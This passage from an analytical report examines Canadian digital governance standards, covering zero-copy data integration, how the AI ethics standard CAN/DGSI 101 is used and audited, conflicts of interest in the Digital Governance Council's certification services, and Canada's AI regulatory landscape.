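Suppose the imaginary lender from the previous section has five applications, for loan intake, risk scoring, payments, customer service and marketing. Each has its own database, so the lender holds five copies of every customer's record. If every application exchanges data with every other, the lender needs ten links (5 × 4 ÷ 2, because each link serves two applications). When a customer moves, the new address has to reach all five databases, and one broken link can leave a department writing to the old address.

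Under the standard, the lender would first separate the customer records from the applications and keep them in one shared source. It would make someone responsible for the records as a "product" with clear rules and users. Next, it would attach access rules to the metadata, so that the same rules applied across all the applications. The scoring tool might be able to read a customer's income, while marketing could read only a name and email address. Finally, each application would connect to the source and work on the record there, so the lender would need five connections and no further copies.

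A change of address then takes one update. If the lender withdraws marketing's permission, marketing loses access to the record because it no longer has its own copy. It is also easier to delete a customer's data and find out who has used it.

The savings grow with the number of applications. Ten applications could need 45 links under the old arrangement, and 20 could need 190, compared with 10 and 20 connections to a shared source. The number of links grows steeply, though not exponentially, as the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data governance — Data collaboration framework* (2025) warns it does. With three applications there is no saving, since both designs need three connections.

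The main reason to choose the standard's design is control over the data, not fewer links. The lender could also get down to five links by installing a central hub that passes copies between applications, but it would still have five copies to protect, correct and delete.

### What the single source costs

If the shared source fails for an hour, all five applications may stop, whereas a payments system with its own database might have kept working. A wrong income figure reaches every application at once, and an intruder who breaks into the source may find all the data in one place. The lender also comes to depend on whoever supplies the source. Backups, spare capacity and careful access rules can reduce these risks, but all cost money.

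Although backups are copies, W. Curtis Preston of Druva, a backup company, saw no conflict with the standard because it concerns the copies that new applications make, according to Blocks and Files' *Canada wants to phase out data copying*. The wording of the 2023 edition supports him, since it required organizations to avoid "application-specific data silos" when they add applications, which leaves room for copies made only for recovery.

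Existing systems are a bigger obstacle. In Greenberg's (2023) *For enterprise APIs, is Zero-Copy Integration the David to big data's Goliath?*, Matt McLarty of MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, compared the idea to public transport in Los Angeles, where a subway makes sense but nobody will tear the city down to build around one. He also said that companies have traditionally kept data for daily operations apart from data for analysis because the two need different kinds of processing. Dan DeMers, who sat on the committee that wrote the standard, told Blocks and Files that it concerns new software and that older systems could feed the shared source through one final copy.

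That answer works better for companies that write their own software. A firm with 120 employees probably buys most of its applications, and each likely comes with its own database. The lender can ask a vendor to use the shared source instead, but it may have to pay extra or do without the product.

Both men had commercial interests in the question. DeMers runs Cinchy, which sells technology for this kind of shared data and created the Data Collaboration Alliance, which announced the standard with the Council. MuleSoft sells software for connecting applications. Standards committees normally include people with products to sell, who often know the subject best, but DeMers's claims about savings need outside evidence. Other suppliers' reactions also suggest that the text was easy to interpret generously. WANdisco, whose product moves data into the cloud, told Blocks and Files that the standard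 supported its technology, and Clumio, a backup company, said the standard validated its position.

### The international version

ISO/IEC 25642, published in October 2025, is the international version of the Canadian standard CAN/DGSI 100-9. ISO/IEC credits the Institute with preparing the text as the 2024 revision of that standard. The joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, then adopted it through the route that the Council gained in 2023. Adoption is an achievement for a small standards body and shows that an international committee found the text acceptable, but it doesn't show that companies save money or protect data better by following the standard.

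The 2023 edition specified "minimum requirements" for zero-copy integration, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *Data governance* (2023), but the international version specifies "minimum recommendations". This change leaves auditors with less to test, because a company can decline a recommendation without failing to comply.

The international text also records who approved the Canadian one. The Data Governance committee had more than 240 members, but only a balloting group of 12 voted: five producers, three users, two people from government and two from general interest. The other members contributed only comments. The group's makeup met the Institute's rule on balance. If the Institute's usual thresholds applied to the group and all 12 voted for or against, nine votes in favour could have approved the draft and four against could have blocked it. The five producers could therefore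 have blocked it by themselves.

The Canadian standard has since gone through a public maintenance review, which ran until 20 January 2026, according to Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Data Governance Standard up for review and comment* (2025). The Digital Governance Standards Institute has also announced a revised edition that aligns with ISO/IEC 25642, so a contract that cites the standard should name the edition. In *Publication of CAN/DGSI 100-9, Revised Edition*, the Institute promises lower costs and compliance risks but gives no measurements.

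### Where the documents overlap and leave gaps

The table separates the documents that govern the use or sale of AI from those that mainly govern data.

| Document | Whom it addresses | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAN/DGSI 128 | Research institutions | Direct: how they use AI |
| DGSI/WA 126 | AI vendors to financial institutions | Direct: how they build and support products |
| CAN/DGSI 138 (draft) | Those who provide or use clinical AI | Direct: oversight, monitoring and what patients see |
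| CAN/DGSI 100-2 | Organizations that give outsiders access to data | Indirect: an AI vendor may be the outsider |
| CAN/DGSI 100-7 | Organizations that look after data | Mostly indirect, but an AI agent may act as steward |
| CAN/DGSI 100-8 | Organizations that depend on digital suppliers | Mostly indirect, with some guidance on AI |
| CAN/DGSI 100-9 | Organizations that build new software | Indirect: AI is one of many users of the data |

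A university hospital could face several of these standards at once. If its researchers train a model on patient records, CAN/DGSI 128 applies to their use of AI. Another National Standard covers the collection, handling and oversight of human research data, according to Lexpert's *Digital Governance Standards Institute releases human research data governance standard*. Part 2 would apply if an outside company helped with the training, and Part 8 if the records sat on a foreign company's servers. If the committee approves CAN/DGSI 138, it would apply once doctors began using the model to treat patients. The hospital would do best to keep one set of records on the model's data, tests and owners, and use it for all five standards.

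The standards offer other organizations very little. A retailer with 5,000 employees that uses AI to screen job applicants is too large for CAN/DGSI 101's intended audience and belongs to none of the three sectors. Part 6 of the data series covers employee information, but handling applicants' files well would not make the screening fair. Even in health care, a tool that only writes up notes from an appointment would probably fall outside a standard on clinical decision support. CPSA's guidance to Alberta physicians does mention tools that create chart notes, so patients there may still be told about the tool.

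ISO/IEC 25642 also covers access to data but not its use. Its introduction presents AI systems as users of the shared data, but a note to its scope excludes the management of data usage, including possible AI applications, and refers readers to two other international standards. The lender could follow the framework closely, let a model train on its customers' records for a month and then withdraw permission, and the model would still keep whatever it had learned from them.

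## Who uses the standards, and how is compliance checked?

An organization can use a standard without following it. For example, a government guide may list it as further reading, a trainer may teach it, or a software company may turn it into a checklist. An audit or certificate is stronger evidence because someone has compared an organization's practices with the text. A law or contract goes further and requires organizations to comply. The table grades the public evidence for CAN/DGSI 101, the AI ethics standard, on this basis.

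| Kind of use | Known examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in guidance or catalogues | A federal guide, an OECD catalogue, Ontario guidelines | Good for the first two, second-hand for Ontario |
| Training and commercial tools | Prodago, NuEnergy.ai, Microsoft | Weak, from one promotional article |
| Audit or certification | KPMG's 2020 program, the Council's AI Ready service | Good evidence that the services existed, but no named organization that passed |
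| Legal or contractual requirement | None known | None |

### The known users

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the 2025 edition of the Canadian standard alongside ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, in its guide for managers of AI systems. The guide supports a voluntary code, and a manager could follow its advice without reading the Canadian standard.

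Most of the other examples come from an unsigned, promotional article in IT World Canada. According to the article, the Council and KPMG Canada launched an AI Ethics Assurance Program in 2020 to give confidence that an organization's controls met the 2019 edition. Prodago had built the standard into its software for managing data and AI, and the Ontario government referred to it in its Transparency Guidelines for Data-Driven Technology in Government. NuEnergy.ai and Microsoft were "beginning to incorporate" the standard into executive training. The article names no customer of any of these companies. The reference in Ontario's guidelines would not by itself oblige a ministry to follow the standard.

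It is hard to tell which of these uses continue. *Building trust in AI*, KPMG Canada's current page on the subject, offers AI assurance but mentions neither the standard nor the 2020 program. KPMG may have ended the program or merged it into a broader service. It is also unclear whether Prodago, NuEnergy.ai and Microsoft still use the standard. Any that do would have had to update their material for the 2025 edition. When the Digital Governance Council expanded its AI courses, it named different partners, including the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute and CPA Ontario, the professional body for the province's accountants.

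Accountants seem to be interested mostly in other standards. CPA Ontario's *Mastering Digital Assurance in the Age of AI* program lists the first edition of CAN/DGSI 101 among many standards that accountants could check. A certificate that CPA Ontario later split off from the program covers data, identity and cybersecurity standards but not CAN/DGSI 101, though the AI material may have moved to another course.

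The OECD's catalogue of AI tools has an entry for the standard, *CAN/DGSI 101*, where users can submit use cases, but it had none in May 2026. The entry for the Council's checking service, *AI Ready Validation and Verification Program*, had none in December 2025. Companies gain little by submitting an example, so the empty entries don't prove that nobody uses the standard. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, so a listing isn't an endorsement.

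The Digital Governance Council could settle much of this by publishing a few numbers. In October 2025, it announced that it had verified digital practices at six times the previous year's rate. That could mean an increase from 2 checks to 12 or from 50 to 300, and the figure covers all of its programs, not only AI. Its *2024 Annual Report highlights* contain no counts, and only members can read the full reports. No public download, certification or survey figures appear to exist for CAN/DGSI 101.

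The standard also has fairly few possible users. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, reports that about 8% of small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI. Many companies in the standard's intended audience have no AI system to apply it to.

### What a check involves

The Digital Governance Council itself sells compliance checks for its standards. Its *AIReady Validation and Verification to CAN/DGSI 101* offers a review or an audit, at prices from $250 to $750. Customers that pass receive a statement and a "trustmark", a logo they can show to their own customers. The Council's *DataReady Validation and Verification Program* offers the same choices at the same prices for the data governance standards.

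Customers also choose between validation and verification. Under ISO/IEC 17029, the international standard for organizations that do this work, validation checks whether a claim about future plans is plausible, while verification checks whether a claim about existing practice is true. An organization that hasn't launched its AI system would therefore have little to verify, but it could seek validation.

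Checks can also differ in depth. *A practical approach to enhancing cybersecurity trust* (Ip, P’ng and Ierullo, 2025) explains that in the Council's similar cybersecurity service, a review relies on what the organization reports about itself, while an audit goes deeper. If the AI service works the same way, the imaginary lender from the earlier sections might pass a validation review with a credible written plan, but a verification audit should require evidence that its staff follow the plan.

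Suppose the lender promises that a loan officer will review all 300 refusals each month, but the officer skips 15 of them. An auditor who pulls 30 files at random has about a one-in-five chance of missing every skipped case. With 60 files, the chance falls to about 3%, but at five minutes a file, the check takes five hours. If an auditor's time costs $150 an hour, that uses the whole $750 and leaves nothing for examining the lender's risk assessment, monitoring or appeals. The Council may subsidize the service, but before relying on the trustmark, a buyer should ask how many records the auditor examined.

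The auditor would also check the lender mostly against the lender's own choices, so a lender with a well-run process could pass even if its tool treats some applicants badly.

No organization appears to have publicly announced passing a check against CAN/DGSI 101. The Digital Governance Council names no customers on the page for its checking service or in its annual highlights. On GitHub, the Council links to a list of public statements, which is a sensible place to check a supplier's claim. However, the flagship schemes it describes on GitHub concern digital trust and digital credentials.

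A supplier that called itself "certified" on the basis of an AI Ready review would probably be overstating what it had bought. The Council describes itself on GitHub as certifying organizations, but AI Ready customers receive a statement of validation or verification. Ip and colleagues point out that the equivalent cybersecurity service is not itself a certification.

### Why cybersecurity is further along

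The cybersecurity service, CyberReady, launched on 6 February 2025 and checks organizations against CAN/DGSI 104, the Council's standard on basic security controls for small and medium organizations. AI Ready seems slightly older, judging by its place in the announcements on the Digital Governance Council's *Validation and Verification* page, but CyberReady has grown more visibly. The Council has extended CyberReady to health care and launched a related service for defence suppliers.

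Part of the explanation may be that security controls are easier to check. An auditor can see whether a company's computers install updates automatically or whether former employees can still log in. It is harder to judge whether a lender has properly weighed the risk of refusing people who would have repaid. CAN/DGSI 104 also has two levels, one for beginners and one for more mature organizations, and comes with templates for assessing risks and answering customers' security questions.

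There is also a commercial reason. Ip and colleagues, lawyers at Osler, note that young companies often struggle to close sales with large customers because of security concerns. Meeting a recognized baseline can shorten those negotiations. Buyers may come to raise similar concerns about AI. Until they do, a small company has less reason to pay for a compliance check.

The federal government has added to the demand for security checks. In March 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced the first phase of a cybersecurity certification program for defence suppliers. The first level involves an annual self-assessment, which created a market for the independent review that the Digital Governance Council now sells. Keith Jansa, the Council's chief executive, argued that a self-assessment is valuable only if others can rely on it. Until 30 January 2026, the Council also included a check against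 its own standard, CAN/DGSI 104, at no extra review fee.

Outside organizations have taken up some of the Institute's other standards. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *CAN/DGSI 127:2025 Certification* covers technology that verifies or estimates a person's age. Schellman, an audit firm, partnered with the Council to assess organizations against its digital identity standard. PlaceSpeak, an online platform for public consultations, took part in a pilot of the Council's digital trust program, according to Biometric Update's *Digital governance continues to firm up in Canada with new frameworks*. An offer to certify doesn't show that anyone has bought it. For CAN/DGSI 101, the closest equivalent to this outside involvement is KPMG's program, which is apparently dormant.

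### Writing standards and selling checks

The Council earns money by checking organizations against standards its own division wrote. This gives it a reason to favour requirements that are easy to sell, and perhaps to be lenient with customers so that more trustmarks are in circulation. It also advises some of the same companies. According to Lexpert's *Digital Governance Council panel now covers AI ethics impact and data governance*, a small business can send its assessment of an AI project's ethical effects to the Council's advisory panel and receive tailored feedback. If that business later bought an AI Ready audit, the Council would be judging practices it had helped shape.

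The rules that the Digital Governance Standards Institute sent to a US regulator in 2024 address part of the problem by giving the Institute no authority over certification and no direct responsibility for it. Staff must also store standards documents separately from certification documents, as the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) requires. The Council also has a certification committee, chaired by its director of verification and assessments, and an impartiality committee.

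Jansa chairs the impartiality committee. As chief executive, he is also responsible for the success of the services whose impartiality the committee is supposed to protect. The rules make it harder for the people who write standards to interfere in a certification decision, but the Council still benefits from both standards writing and certification. The SCC accredits the Institute to write standards, but that accreditation doesn't cover the Council's audits.

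The two activities overlapped in the case of the digital sovereignty standard, CAN/DGSI 100-8. During 2025, the Digital Governance Council sold checks against the new edition before the Institute had published it, and promised early customers a free follow-up review after publication. These checks tested the draft in practice, but they also gave the Council an interest in keeping the committee's later changes small, because customers were already paying to be checked against the draft.

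*Discerning Signal from Noise*, a white paper from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, defines certification as the work of "an independent body". The Council is independent of a lender that buys only an audit. Its independence is more doubtful if the lender is also a member, because the Council earns far more from a $20,000 annual membership than from a $750 audit.

The Council can justify offering audits, but not leaving its chief executive in charge of impartiality. The audit fees are too small to be much of a temptation, volunteers rather than Council staff vote on the standards, and a new standard may not attract an outside auditor until someone has shown that there is a market. Appointing an outside chair and publishing the number of organizations that pass and fail would be inexpensive improvements.

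### Competition from ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, national bodies such as the SCC accredit certifiers, and the certifiers audit companies.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) piloted this system in 2023 with ATB, an Alberta financial institution, and the AI company Fairly AI (Responsible AI Institute, *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*). ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organization's management, so the pilot also tested requirements for AI systems themselves (Standards Council of Canada, *SCC AI Accreditation Pilot Lessons Learned Report*, 2024). Sartoretto (2025) reports in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that MHM Advisory then became the first certifier the SCC accredited for the standard.

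In August 2026, KPMG Canada (2026) announced that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. The announcement is better evidence of use than anything public about CAN/DGSI 101 because it identifies both the company and the auditor. The choice of standard is also notable because the firm helped launch an assurance program for the Canadian standard in 2020.

The choice is limited evidence, though, because KPMG is far too large to belong to the intended audience of CAN/DGSI 101 and sells advice on preparing for ISO/IEC 42001. In KPMG Canada's *ISO 42001 responsible AI principles* (2026), the firm says that going through certification gave it first-hand experience to use with clients.

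Smaller organizations can also use ISO/IEC 42001, but it is demanding. The lender would need internal audits, reviews by its leaders and evidence of continual improvement. This might be worthwhile if a foreign bank or a large customer demanded the certificate. Otherwise, CAN/DGSI 101 would be a cheaper place to start, because the lender could download it free and use it without any outside check. A buyer should still read the scope of any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since KPMG's own certification applies to a defined scope and a lender's might leave out the loan tool.

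CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, Accessibility Standards Canada's standard on AI and people with disabilities, competes less directly. The lender could use it to check whether its online application works for a blind applicant, and use CAN/DGSI 101 to organize its wider risk management. But a small firm may have time for only one, and the accessibility standard has federal support. In the 2026 strategy, the Government of Canada promises to promote it and describes it as the first of its kind in the world.

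### Why the law doesn't require it

Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025. It would have imposed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" systems, and standards could have helped companies show that they were meeting those duties. The bill had once seemed likely to pass, and the Standards Council of Canada still called it "forthcoming" in its 2024 pilot report.

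The government did not revive the act in its strategy of 4 June 2026. It promised new privacy and online safety laws, along with measures on deepfakes and chatbots. *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, tells businesses to expect targeted regulation of particular risks rather than a single AI law. A targeted law could still refer to a national standard, but the strategy contains no plan to make CAN/DGSI 101 mandatory.

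Under the strategy, the government will renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program, which is meant to support testing and certification. It will also create a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. The strategy doesn't mention the Digital Governance Council or CAN/DGSI 101.

The new program will certify products, so it doesn't fit well with CAN/DGSI 101, which covers how an organization manages them. A vendor's loan tool might deserve a certificate even if the lender used it carelessly. The government could still use parts of the standard when it writes the program's criteria, but others are making their own proposals. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Trust through Governance* recommends requiring UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment.

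Federal purchasing puts little pressure on companies to follow the standards. Companies on the Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* may pledge to ask departments for the results of their impact assessments. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the government doesn't consider it when awarding contracts. A department could require compliance with CAN/DGSI 101 in a contract, but none is known to have done so.

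The Digital Governance Standards Institute has also sought official recognition abroad. In 2024 it asked the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for recognition under a rule on consumers' access to their financial data, citing its standards for open finance, data access and digital identity. CAN/DGSI 101 appeared only in the list of publications at the back of the request, so recognition would probably have done little for that standard. The outcome is unclear, and the Council didn't mention the bureau when it celebrated its international recognition in October 2025.

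### The argument over voluntary standards

Independent critics seem to have given little attention to CAN/DGSI 101. The closest criticism comes from Ip and colleagues, lawyers who warn that CyberReady could create a "false sense of security" if the Council doesn't check controls rigorously. The warning applies at least as strongly to AI Ready, because its format is similar and its subject is vaguer. The lawyers also see CyberReady as a practical option for companies that can't afford a full security program. The Council's reply, in Jansa's comments on defence suppliers, is that an outside review is worth more than a company's word. That is true if the reviewer looks at real records, so the depth of the audit matters more than whether a company has a trustmark.

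A broader criticism is about who decides what certification is for. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (2024) recommends that governments lead in setting the fundamental objectives of AI certification and train experts in assessing compliance. Its recommendations are global, but they fit Canada well because a committee of volunteers has a weak mandate to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

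Supporters answer that voluntary standards can be changed faster than laws. The Responsible AI Institute, which has a stake in the matter because it develops certification schemes, argues that standards and certification can apply the aims of regulation in many different settings and be updated quickly to reflect new research. Canada's experience supports the point about speed. The Digital Governance Standards Institute published a second edition of its AI standard and began revising it again while Parliament failed to pass a general AI law. But a lender faces no penalty for ignoring the standard, and its loan applicants have no way of knowing whether it does.
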